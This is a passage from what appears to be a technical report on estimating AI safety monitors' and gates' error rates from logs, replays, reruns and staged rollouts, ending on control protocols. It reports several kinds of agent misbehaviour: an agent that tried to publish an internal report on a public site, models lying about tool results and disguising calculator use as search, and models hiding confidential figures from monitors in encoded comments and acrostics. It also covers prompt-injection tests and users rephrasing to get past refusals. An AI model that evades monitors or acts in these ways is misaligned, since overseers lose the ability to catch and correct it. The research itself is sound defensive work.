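| The second reviewer used the same evidence and rules | Compare the case files and the versions of the rules | A change of rules or a new document looks like a monitor's error |
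| Few successful appeals or confirmed reports were mistakes | Have someone judge a sample again without seeing the first result | Both lower limits may be too high |
| D covers every system that blocks harmful content of this kind | List all such systems | The ceiling on recall may be too low |

The second assumption matters for chatbots. If a toxicologist wins an appeal by proving where she works, the monitor may still have decided correctly on the evidence it had. Errors are harder to detect when the monitor and the reviewers misread a rule in the same way, because wrongly blocked users will lose their appeals and the limits will be loose without anyone noticing.

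A monitor can miss many harmful exchanges even when users report few of them. Thousands of people may see a harmful post on a social network and report it, but a user who has just obtained weapons instructions from a chatbot has no reason to complain. For the most dangerous misses, C will therefore be close to zero and the upper limit close to 100%.

Agarwal and colleagues also warn against testing a monitor by checking whether the number of reversals exceeds an audit's 95% upper limit on wrongful blocks. If the audit is sound, its limit falls below the true number of wrongful blocks at most 5% of the time, so reversals can exceed the limit no more often than that, however bad the monitor is. Reversals above the limit would therefore suggest a fault in the records or the audit.

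### Adding sampling error

The 13–89% range for the miss rate assumes that every released request has a correct label. If people label only the earlier random sample of 10,000, the 95% interval for the number of harmful requests that neither monitor blocks is 470 to 1,810. The miss rate could then be as low as 7%, using the lower end of that interval and the most favourable labels for blocked requests, or as high as 91%, using the upper end and the least favourable labels. Labelling more released requests would narrow this range towards 13–89%, but even labelling all of them could not narrow it further.

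Comparing the monitors requires less labelling here too, because harm that neither monitor blocks doesn't affect the comparison. The number of harmful requests among the 3,000 that only the new monitor blocks is still uncertain. If people label 500 of those 3,000 and find 100 harmful, the 95% interval for that number is about 500 to 700. The new monitor has fewer misses if b is below that number, which is then known only to within the interval instead of being exactly 600.

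When both limits are themselves estimates, the usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the lower limit to 1.96 above the upper one. Susmann and colleagues note that a smaller multiple may be enough if the limits are far apart, because the true value can't be close to both. For a 95% interval, that multiple would be about 1.64. The smoothness bounds are harder to handle because they depend on the chance of harm at particular points, often right beside the threshold, and estimates of that chance improve only slowly as data accumulate. Khan and colleagues therefore leave confidence intervals for these bounds to future work.

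Sampling error can prevent a method from approving an upgrade even when no label is missing in principle. Li's compromise rule made the difference from the old rule identifiable, but the test sets held only 57 to 132 tasks each. After Li allowed for chance variation, the lower limit on the improvement was not above zero in any of 15 runs, so the method approved no upgrades.

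## Agents that are stopped, refused or allowed to retry

The calculations so far treat each request separately, so they count a blocked request as causing no further harm. But an AI agent may take dozens of actions in one run, and it can respond to a block. A stopping gate ends the run when it blocks an action. A retry gate refuses the action and lets the agent continue, so the harm it prevents depends on what the agent tries next.

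Retry gates are now common in coding tools, including Anthropic's coding agent and Cursor's code editor. Cursor's monitor sends the agent an explanation of each block, and the agent can often narrow the action or choose a different tool. Only about 7% of chats that use this monitor interrupt the user at least once, so the agent usually handles blocks itself.

An agent's second attempt can be worse than its first. Anthropic describes a session in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked the second attempt. A technical fault caused the first failure, but a refusal could lead to the same kind of workaround.

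### Same miss rate, different harm

If blocks never changed what an agent did next, per-action error rates could be enough to predict how runs end. Suppose each of an agent's 50 actions has a 1% chance of being harmful and the monitor misses 28% of harmful actions, all independently. Ray gives the formula for this case:

share of runs with a missed harmful action = 1 − (1 − harmful share × miss rate)^steps

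The result is about 13% of runs, compared with 39% without a monitor. (Ray has a separate bound for attackers who tamper with what the monitor reads.)

The formula fails once the agent reacts to blocks. Ray illustrates this with a small model in which an agent proposes an action that scores high or low. The run ends if the gate allows the action. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always scores low.

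| First proposal's score | Share of runs | Chance that the first proposal is harmful | Chance that the second is harmful, after a block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 20% | 2% |

With no gate, 44% of runs end in harm. A gate that blocks high-scoring proposals misses 27% of harmful first proposals, so with a stopping gate, 12% of runs still end in harm. With a retry gate, the agent makes a second proposal in the 40% of runs where the first scored high. These second proposals all score low, so the gate lets them through, and 60% of them are harmful. That adds 24 percentage points, so 36% of runs end in harm. This is three times as many as with the stopping gate, although the monitor and its miss rate on first proposals are the same.

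A retry gate can block fewer harmless proposals for the same rate of harm if it takes earlier scores into account, since a low-scoring proposal is much more suspicious after a high-scoring one. When harm is limited to 5% of runs, the best gate that uses earlier scores blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for the best gate that uses only fixed score thresholds.

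### Two systems with identical logs

The figures in the table's last column describe how the agent responds to a block. A log recorded without blocks contains no such responses, and Ray proves that the rest of the log can't replace them.

The proof compares two systems in which an agent proposes two actions and the monitor gives every action the same score. Suppose that in both systems the first action is harmful in 20% of runs. If the gate allows it, the second action is always harmless. Without blocking, the two systems therefore produce identical logs, and the monitor has identical error rates on them. After a block, the agent in system A proposes something harmless, while the agent in system B proposes a new violation half the time. (The proof works for any probabilities strictly between zero and one.)

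Because the scores are all the same, a gate that must prevent all harm has to block every first action. In system A it can then allow the second, so it wrongly blocks 0.8 harmless actions per run. In system B it must also block the second, so it wrongly blocks 1.3. If the developer of system B assumed it worked like system A and set the gate to block only the first action, harm would rise from 20% of runs to 50%. No estimate based only on unblocked runs and the monitor's scores can distinguish the two systems, no matter how long the log is.

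A log made under a retry gate contains agents' responses to refusals. These help predict the error rates of a new gate that refuses similar actions, but not of one that refuses actions the old gate always allowed.

### Attacks that succeeded only with a gate

Ray also looked for this effect in a real agent, using AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in the text that an agent's tools return. A small open model attempted 949 combinations of task and attack, once without a gate and once with each of two gates. The stricter gate blocked 78% of the agent's actions and reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. The share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%, less than one might expect from the block rate. The lighter gate blocked 12% of actions and reduced successful attacks to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

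All 45 successful attacks came from 389 of the combinations. Ray reran those 389 with and without a gate and recorded each outcome. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 only when it was on. With the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only when it was off and 22 only when it was on. Ray says the attacks that succeeded only with the gate on "prove feedback", and attributes them to blocks that led the agent to act differently.

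That conclusion is too strong, because an agent can also take a different path by chance. Between the first set of runs and the second, the number of successful attacks on the same 389 combinations fell from 45 to 38 with no gate and rose from 4 to 9 with the stricter gate. On the travel-booking tasks, the lighter gate blocked nothing in the first set, yet 9 attacks succeeded with it and 8 without it, so at least one attack succeeded only with the gate on, and a block can't have caused that.

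Such differences are normal even when the model's randomness setting is zero, as Ray's was. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the same 500 tasks ten times. With the setting at zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. In two attempts at one task, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then worded its next thought slightly differently. It searched a single file in one attempt and failed, but searched a whole folder in the other and succeeded.

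The stricter gate's benefit is real, because chance alone would produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other, and the split was 34 to 5. But the 5 attacks, and the lighter gate's 22, may be ordinary variation. Running the ungated agent again with the same records would show how many outcomes change without any gate. The proof is unaffected, because it shows only that such feedback is possible and that an ungated log cannot rule it out.

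### Replaying each run to the first difference

Zhao and colleagues developed AGENT-RISK, a method for working out how much an analyst can learn about a new gate from a log and which runs need new evidence. The analyst replays the old and new gates on each logged run until their decisions first differ, then sorts the runs into three groups.

| Group | What the new gate does | How to find the outcome |
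|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Makes the same decision as the old gate at every step | Read it from the log |
| Stopped | Ends the run at the first difference | Read the log up to that point and state what a stop leads to |
| Continuing | Makes a different decision, after which the agent carries on | Rerun the agent, use similar logged cases or calculate bounds |

The new gate's harm rate is the number of harmful runs in the three groups combined, divided by the number of all runs.

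Suppose a gate that allowed everything recorded a run of four steps with scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A new gate with a threshold of 0.94 would first act differently at the third step. A stopping gate would prevent any harm that occurred at the third or fourth step, but not at the first two. With a retry gate, the logged fourth step doesn't show what the agent would do after a refusal, because the agent took that step without having been refused.

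The method depends on two main assumptions. The first is that only the gate changes, while the model, its tools, its users and the software that runs it stay the same. A developer who installs a new model together with the new gate breaks this assumption. When Zhao and colleagues gave a newer model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged runs, it reproduced none of the runs. The second assumption is that the agent does not anticipate the gate, so it behaves exactly as it did in the log until the gate first acts.

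The developer must also decide how much harm to expect after a run is stopped. Zhao and colleagues count a stop as a failed task that causes no further harm. This may underestimate the harm if the gate stops an agent halfway through moving a database. In one log of 1,000 runs, replay estimated a harm rate of 3.9% for a new stopping gate, which stopped 372 runs before any harm occurred. If about one in six of those stops later caused harm, the rate would be 10%.

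### Stricter gates, looser gates and long runs

As with responses that the old monitor cut off, an analyst can replay a stricter stopping gate on a looser gate's log, but not the reverse. If the old gate had used a threshold of 0.94 in the four-step example, the log would end at the third action, and the analyst could not work out what would have happened at a threshold of 0.99.

A replacement monitor often stops some runs earlier than the old one did and others later. The analyst can replay the runs it stops earlier but needs reruns or bounds for those it stops later. With retry gates, a run belongs in the continuing group if the new gate would change any decision before the last step, in either direction. If the new gate would refuse exactly the actions the old gate refused, the run still counts as agreeing, and its log includes what the agent did after each refusal.

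Weighting whole runs is impractical because hardly any long run matches the new gate at every step. Stopping gates also avoid this problem. In a log of 600 runs with up to 40 steps each, Zhao and colleagues found that a stopping gate's estimated harm rate barely changed after the first 15 steps. For a retry gate with the same threshold, the share of runs that matched the gate fell from 77% at the first step to 57% by the fortieth, and the range of possible harm rates widened from 1.8–3.0% to 4.3–47.3%.

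Zhao and colleagues compared replay with live stopping gates in three settings. Two used command-line tasks in a sandbox (a sealed-off test computer), and one used a simulated airline booking service.

| Setting | Harm rate from replay | Harm rate with the live gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Command-line tasks, smaller model | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Command-line tasks, larger model | 23.0–23.3% | 22.4–22.6% |
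| Airline bookings | 46.3% | 46.2% |

All three pairs agree to within 3 percentage points, the margin the team set in advance, but that margin is generous. In the first setting it is almost as large as the harm rate. In the airline setting the gate reduced harm by only about 5 points, from 51.2%, so replay's estimate could have been off by more than half of that reduction and still passed.

### Whether harm came before the stop

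Many logs record only whether a run ended in harm, not when the harm occurred. The analyst then can't tell whether a stopping gate would have prevented the harm, and has to allow that all of it may have come before the stop.

Zhao and colleagues used 300 command-line runs to measure how much it matters to record when harm occurs. When the log recorded harm at every step, replay left 12 harmful runs, counting one uncertain case, and the 95% upper limit on the new gate's harm rate was 6.4%. Without the timing, 37 runs might have been harmful, and the limit rose to 15.9%. A developer who had promised to keep the harm rate below 10% could therefore use the first log, but not the second, to show that the gate met the promise.

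A longer log does not solve this problem. With 1,000 runs, the limits were 5.1% with the timing and 11.1% without it. The timing shows that 39 of these runs were harmful before the stop or without one. When the timing is unknown, 94 might have been, so the two limits would never converge, however many runs were logged.

Sometimes an analyst can recover the timing later. In the airline setting, the state of the booking database depends only on the agent's tool calls, so Zhao and colleagues ran their automatic harm checker on the stored calls and found the timing in all 1,200 runs. They could also recompute all 3,589 of the monitor's scores in the 300-run log, because that monitor always gave the same score to the same input. If a monitor's scores vary on the same input, the developer has to store them. To estimate how much time or money a gate would save, an analyst also needs to know how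 much of each every step used, because a stopped run has already used some of its budget.

### Two retry gates and 7,200 runs

The largest experiment by Zhao and colleagues tested whether reruns could supply the information about retry gates that a log lacks. An open model with 27 billion parameters carried out command-line tasks. Harm meant breaking one of four written rules, for example by using the network or changing files outside the permitted folders. The team recorded 7,200 runs with no blocking and saved a copy of the sandbox before every high-scoring action. They considered two retry gates, a lenient one with a high threshold and a strict one with a lower threshold.

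For each run that a gate would have blocked, the sandbox was restored to its state just before the first block. The agent received its logged history and a refusal, then continued under the new gate. The predictions were fixed before the results of live tests on the same tasks were read.

| Harm rate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bounds from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
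| Log plus reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The lenient gate would have blocked something in 14% of the runs and the strict gate in 41%. The strict gate would have blocked nothing in 4,271 runs, so these would have matched the log, and 387 of them were harmful. In another 92 runs, the first block would have come at the last step, leaving no chance to retry, and 23 of these were already harmful. The other 2,837 runs would have continued after the first block. If all of them had ended in harm, the harm rate would have been (387 + 23 + 2,837) ÷ 7,200, or 45.1%. In the reruns, 730 of them ended in harm, so the estimated rate is (387 + 23 + 730) ÷ 7,200, or 15.8%. About 310 of the 730 had already caused harm before the block, and about 420 caused it only after a refusal.

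The team had decided in advance to approve a gate only if the 95% limits put harm at 25% at most and task success at 37% at least. The log alone did not provide enough evidence to decide on either gate. With the reruns, the team could approve the strict gate and reject the lenient one, and the live tests led to the same decisions.

Simpler ways of using the log gave less accurate estimates. Treating each refusal as the end of the run gave the lower end of each range, which was 4.3 points too low for the lenient gate and 6.5 points too low for the strict one. Someone relying on those estimates would have approved the lenient gate and rejected the strict one, because a run that ends early also counts as a failed task. Deleting the blocked actions and keeping the rest of each logged run gave 31.1% for the lenient gate and 19.0% for the strict one, both more than 2 points too high.

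The method also worked for retry gates in the other two settings. For the smaller model on command-line tasks, it predicted a harm rate of 2.9%, and the live rate was 3.0%. For airline bookings, it predicted 49.8%, which matched the live rate. But the live rate was higher than the prediction in all four comparisons, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. For the two gates in the large experiment, the 90% intervals for the difference exclude zero, so reruns probably understate harm a little. A developer whose estimate falls just under a safety limit should allow for that.

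### What reruns cost

The reruns for both gates took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, 15% of the 204,875 calls in the live tests. But the live tests were larger than necessary. Zhao and colleagues calculated that about 2,232 live runs per gate would have been enough to reach both correct decisions at least 90% of the time, and a test of that size would need about twice as many calls as the reruns.

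Reruns need fewer calls only if the log already exists, and recording it took another 102,779 calls. A developer who had to record the log first would need about twice as many calls in total as for the smaller live test. Reruns still have the advantage that any harm happens in a sandbox.

The developer must also save the sandbox states before knowing which gates to test. The team saved 16,456 states, which used 441 gigabytes of storage and took about three seconds per state. A gate with a fixed threshold can first block only at an action that scores higher than every earlier action in the run, so the team needed to save only the states before such actions. That would have reduced the total to 6,332 states and 173 gigabytes.

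It isn't necessary to rerun every continuing run, either. Rerunning a random 500 of the strict gate's 2,837 would have added a standard error of only about 0.7 points to the estimated harm rate.

### Restoring an agent partway through a run

Reruns give the right answer only if the restored agent behaves as it would have in the live system. When Zhao and colleagues first tried to restore runs partway through, all ten of their checks failed. After they began saving complete copies of the sandbox, all 3,961 reruns in the large experiment passed, though the checks compared only files. Real deployments are harder to restore because they involve things a developer can't copy, such as a customer's bank account or the memory of a colleague who has read the agent's email.

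An error in restoration affects only the runs that continue, which are 39% of runs under the strict gate. If the error changes the chance of harm in those runs by up to 5 points, it changes the overall harm rate by up to 2 points. If the error could be larger than about 23 points, its effect could be as large as the whole gap between the gate's 15.8% harm rate and the 25% limit, and no number of reruns would be enough to approve the gate.

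Restarting a task in a clean sandbox is a poor substitute for resuming from a saved copy of the work. In another experiment, one agent began a task and a second agent took over its files. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of live runs. It broke them in about 12% of runs that started from a saved copy of the first agent's work, but in 17.8% of runs that started the same tasks in a clean sandbox.

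In the airline setting, the team restored the booking database by repeating the logged changes instead of copying the whole system. Repeating the changes requires a log that separates refused actions from completed ones. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests gates on the same airline tasks. Its test software grades a run by repeating the recorded actions in a fresh copy with no gate. The experimenters first delete refused actions from the record, because otherwise a booking change that the gate had refused could go through in the copy.

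### Telling the agent about the gate

A developer can easily break the assumption that the agent doesn't anticipate the gate by describing the gate in the agent's instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a stopping gate on 400 combinations of task and random seed. The gate stopped 153 runs when the instructions did not mention it and 181 when they did. Replay from runs without the announcement had predicted about 152 stops.

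The increase of 7 percentage points has a 95% interval of 2 to 12 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Knowing about the gate may have changed how the agent acted, but any other change to its instructions might have done the same, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The announcement made the prediction of how often the gate would stop the agent inaccurate, but there was no sign that it made the agent more or less dangerous, since harm occurred in 10 of the 400 runs in both cases.

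A developer who plans to announce a new gate should therefore also announce it to the agent during testing. An agent also discovers a retry gate the first time the gate refuses an action. Reruns capture how that refusal affects the rest of the run, but not what happens if the agent keeps notes and starts its next task already knowing what the gate refuses.

All the agents in these experiments came from one family of open models, Qwen, and worked in only two environments, command-line tasks and airline bookings. None was trying to evade the monitor. An agent trying to evade it could learn from each refusal what the monitor catches, so the harm rates measured here after a refusal would be a poor predictor of what that agent did next.

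## Changes in users, models and traffic after the switch

Every estimate so far describes the traffic in the log. Even if the analyst is right that the new monitor would have missed 28% of last month's harmful requests and flagged 0.54% of the harmless ones, next month's rates can still differ because the mix of requests drifts, the developer replaces the model that the monitor watches, or people respond to the new monitor. A log usually gives a fair idea of how much traffic drifts, but it contains nothing written by a new model or by a user whom the new monitor has refused.

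### When the mix of requests drifts

A higher share of harmful requests doesn't by itself change either error rate. If harmful requests doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 per million but were of the same kinds as before, the new monitor would still miss 28% of them. Its flag rate would rise from 0.9% to about 1.3%, and its precision from 40% to about 57%.

A change in the kinds of harm does affect the new monitor's miss rate. In the log, the old monitor blocked 3,400 harmful requests, most of them blatant, and released 1,600. The new monitor misses 12% of the blocked requests and 62.5% of the released ones, or 28% overall. If next month's harmful requests included 1,600 of the kind the old monitor blocked and 3,400 of the kind it released, the new monitor's miss rate would rise to 46% with no change to the monitor.

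To look for such drift before launch, the analyst can replay the new monitor on each week of the log separately to see how much its flag rate varies, and label a sample from each month to see how much its error rates vary, within the limits of the labels. A stricter check is to set aside the latest month, forecast its rates from the earlier months, and measure how far off the forecast is. If such forecasts are usually off by five percentage points, the forecast for next month should be considered uncertain by at least that much. These checks don't help with new kinds of requests, such as those that arrive after the developer adds image uploads or opens the service in another country.

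### When the developer replaces the watched model

A new model can immediately make a monitor that reads the model's output better or worse, but it doesn't directly affect a monitor that reads only users' messages.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the same monitor, a language model, judged the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the monitor read only the tested model's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), it did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally did worse on Astra when it read everything, but it did better when it read only the model's actions and outputs.

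Much of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence the monitor needed. One of the gains was not reassuring, because both models leaked confidential figures in that test and Astra's leaks were just easier to spot. Astra usually hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. False alarms also depended on the model being monitored. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the monitor wrongly suspected Sol more often than Astra, because Sol's legitimate attempts included temporary hacks that it later removed. A developer who had measured these monitors on Sol's logs would have overestimated or underestimated their performance on Astra, depending on what the monitor read.

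The old log contains users' messages, so the developer can have the new model answer them before launch and run the monitor on the results. OpenAI has tested how well forecasts made this way match what happens after release.

### Forecasts for four releases of ChatGPT's model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from the deployment of GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each from those of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team picked user messages at random, kept each conversation only up to that message (the prefix), and had the next model write a new response. An AI grader with fixed instructions then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of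 dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. After that model's release, the same grader judged its real responses.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes, which it measured from 7 to 21 days after release. The table gives some results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
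|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted.

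The simulation's high correlation with the observed rates is limited evidence of its accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the order roughly right will score well. For GPT-5.4, the log-scale correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The two forecasts also have nearly equal median errors, and the no-change forecast was never wrong by much more than a factor of five.

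The team's own test gave much the same result. It scored each forecast by the probability the forecast had assigned to the counts later observed. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). The comparison had looked better for the simulation (p = 0.20) before the team corrected a mistyped figure for fabricated facts under GPT-5.2 from 74 to 267.7.

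The simulation did better where rates changed more. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't know in advance which categories will change, but a large predicted change is worth investigating. On the 13 large changes where both methods apply, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, did so for 7.

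### Changed conversations or imperfect simulation

A forecast can fail because users write different things to the new model, or because the simulated responses differ from the model's responses in deployment. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond to prefixes from its own deployment.

| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated and real GPT-5.4 responses, both on GPT-5.4 conversations | Only the way the responses were produced | Imperfect simulation |
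| Simulated GPT-5.4 responses on GPT-5.2 conversations and on GPT-5.4 conversations | Only the prefixes | Changed conversations |

Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live system, and has since fixed that software. The two kinds of error sometimes partly cancelled, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that either one was small.

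Tools make simulation harder because a search or a file may give a different result today. For coding agents, the team had another language model imitate the tools. When that model had little information to work from, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the model could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, a collection of past tool results, and read-only network services.

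The conversations also changed while a single model was in use. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a deployment than between deployments, though OpenAI's adjustments to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones would probably have worked better. Forecasts based on WildChat, a much older set of conversations collected from different users in 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data.

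### What carries over to a new monitor

The study changes the model and keeps the measurement fixed, whereas a developer who replaces a monitor changes the measurement and keeps the model. This removes much of the largest source of error, because the new monitor can score stored responses instead of simulated ones. That error remains for responses that the old monitor prevented or cut short, and for reruns of agents.

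The predictions still have error because conversations change after the switch. The factor of 2.5 roughly indicates how much a rare event's frequency can change between releases, but it isn't an error margin for a miss rate, which depends on the kinds of harm and not the amount. The factor may also be too low for monitors. A new model changes the answers everyone gets, whereas a new monitor mostly affects people whose requests it blocks. Those people have an immediate reason to write something else, and their requests largely determine the miss rate.

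The study also compares forecast and actual rates of flags, not of correct flags. The same AI grader produced both figures, so if it consistently misses some kind of dishonesty, both will be too low but still agree. OpenAI has since used the method on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors that read everything generally did worse on Astra, so part of that drop may be misbehaviour they missed. For example, if the catch rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, half as many flags would mean only a third less misbehaviour.

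Very rare harm is out of reach. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

The procedure is worth copying. A developer can write down the new monitor's expected error rates before launch, settle the labelling rules, measure the same rates a few weeks later, and check whether the forecast was more accurate than assuming the old monitor's rates would continue.

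### When users rephrase after a refusal

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. In an example from *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a lender charges higher interest to people its model predicts will default, which makes them more likely to default. With a different model, the lender would charge some of them less, and they might repay. Records made under the first model are therefore a poor guide to the second model's accuracy.

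The mathematics starts from D(θ), the distribution of cases that arises when model θ is in use. Let ℓ(z, θ) be the loss when the model handles case z, here 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest, which *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) defines for models in general, is called the performative risk:

performative risk of the new monitor = average of ℓ(z, new) over cases from D(new)

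replay estimate = average of ℓ(z, new) over cases from D(old)

Both lines average the same loss, but over different cases, and logging more data from D(old) will not make D(old) match D(new). For a miss rate, both averages cover only harmful cases.

Suppose 1,000 users each want a harmful answer. The old monitor misses 32% of first attempts and the new one 28%, as in the running example. Half of the users who are refused try once more in different words. The old monitor misses 20% of these second attempts, but the new one misses 60% because it relies more on particular phrases.

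| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| First attempts missed | 320 | 280 |
| Users who rephrase | 340 | 360 |
| Second attempts missed | 68 | 216 |
| Users who get a harmful answer | 388 | 496 |
| Miss rate over all attempts | 29% | 36% |

Replaying only first attempts makes the new monitor look better, even though it lets 28% more users get what they want. The analyst can also replay the 340 rephrased requests in the log, but users wrote those to get past the old monitor, and what they would try against the new one may be quite different. The log also doesn't show how many people would rephrase after the new monitor refused them.

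Before launch, developers can still use the log to measure how often refused users try again, how much they change their wording, and whether they behaved differently after earlier threshold changes. Paid testers who face the new monitor can supply some of the rephrasings the log lacks, though they may be more persistent than ordinary users. Agents can also react to a monitor. In one experiment, a stopping gate stopped more runs once the agent's instructions mentioned it.

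Developers can retrain the monitor on the rephrased requests, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that each new model shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues look for an equilibrium, meaning a model that is the best one for the data its own deployment produces. A monitor may never reach one if attackers keep looking for new wording.

### Staged rollout with a comparison group

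In a staged rollout, the developer uses the new monitor for a small, randomly chosen share of users, keeps the old one for a similar group over the same period, and extends the new one to more users if the results are good. Users in the first group see the new monitor's refusals and respond to them, which never happens in replay or shadow deployment.

The comparison group has to be concurrent. If a news story doubles the number of people asking about poisons in the week of the launch, a comparison with the previous week will make the extra harm look like an effect of the new monitor. When both groups are observed in the same week, the news story and any update to the watched model affect both.

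A rollout still leaves blocked requests unlabeled, because each monitor blocks what it flags. But with random assignment, the groups differ only by chance in how many people want something harmful, so the developer can compare harmful answers per user by labeling only the released requests. In the example above, with 1,000 such users in each group, the difference would be 10.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 15.

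Real groups contain far fewer people seeking harm. If each group sent 50,000 requests and nobody rephrased, the running example's rates would give about 80 harmful releases under the old monitor and 70 under the new one. Even with perfect labels, that difference of 10 would have a standard error of about 12 from chance alone. An early stage can therefore reveal a disastrous monitor but can't confirm a modest improvement.

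The developer should assign users or organisations, not single requests, to one monitor or the other, so that someone who rephrases a request is checked by the same monitor again. But people in one group can still tell those in the other which wording works, and an attacker with several accounts can look for the weaker monitor. Attackers also have little reason to study a monitor that covers only 5% of users, so a short rollout will probably understate how they respond to a full launch. Keeping a small group on the old monitor for some months after the full launch would help show whether the new one is getting worse.

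### Detecting drift without labels

After launch, the developer needs to know when the estimates have gone out of date, preferably without labelling thousands of requests every week. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train small probes on a safety classifier's internal activity to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong. One probe handles cases the classifier calls safe, where the only possible error is a miss, and another handles cases it calls unsafe, where the only possible error is a false alarm. Their software counts the verdicts that look doubtful and sends an alert if the count stays above its normal level.

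They tested this on an open classifier, Llama-Guard-3, with public data. They took ten categories of harmful material that the probes had not seen in training and mixed in one at a time, raising its share of traffic steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. They ran each category ten times, and the method raised an alarm in all 100 runs. At the median alarm, the new material made up 11.5% of traffic, and roughly 420 items of it would have arrived.

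The more elaborate method raised a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift. A standard statistical test for a shift in the score distribution raised none in those runs and also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median of 13.4%. The more elaborate method was slightly faster. Its other advantage is that the developer can repair its probes, which also correct doubtful verdicts. In 79 of 100 trials, a repair restored performance to within 5 percentage points of its earlier level, and the median trial used 600 labels.

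These simulated campaigns were very large. In the chatbot example, all harmful requests together make up 0.5% of traffic, so a campaign that reached 11.5% would be 23 times as large. An attack that doubled the amount of harm would be far smaller than any campaign the test showed the method could detect.

Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the average of the probes' estimates equals the true error rate only if the probes are calibrated to current traffic, and that drift can break that calibration. An alarm is therefore a reason to collect new labels, not a measurement of the new error rate. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. When they ran five series of campaigns one after another, updating the normal level after each repair, two series ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. Without an alarm there were no new labels, so the monitoring couldn't show whether the campaign had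 done any harm.

The method also needs access to the classifier's internal activity, which a developer who rents a monitor through an online service will not have. A version that used only the classifier's confidence score caught far fewer of the classifier's misses, because the classifier had confidently labeled many of them "safe". Sandoval and Topcu tested only single-turn English exchanges and did not test drift from a live system. A developer who relies on such alarms should still label a small random sample of released requests at regular intervals, since that can reveal misses where the classifier and its probes are both confident.

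## Whether log-based estimates hold for control protocols

A control protocol is a set of rules for monitoring and restricting a model that may be working against its overseers. In a simple protocol, a monitor scores every action a coding agent attempts, people review the ten most suspicious each day before they take effect, and the rest go ahead. If another developer used the same monitor as a guardrail, its miss rate would be an average over the harmful cases that happened to occur. The control protocol needs a different estimate because it has to work against whatever harmful actions a capable, uncooperative model would choose.

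### Average case and worst case

Suppose a coding agent's log contains 1,000 harmful actions, all of them honest mistakes. The figures are invented.

| Harmful action | Number in the log | Missed by the new monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deleting files the user wanted to keep | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Using a password without permission | 290 | 58 (20%) |
| Weakening a security setting | 10 | 9 (90%) |

Let m(x) be the chance that the monitor misses harmful action x. A strategy is any method the model could find, using the information it has, for choosing harmful actions.

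average-case miss rate = average of m(x) over the harmful actions in the log

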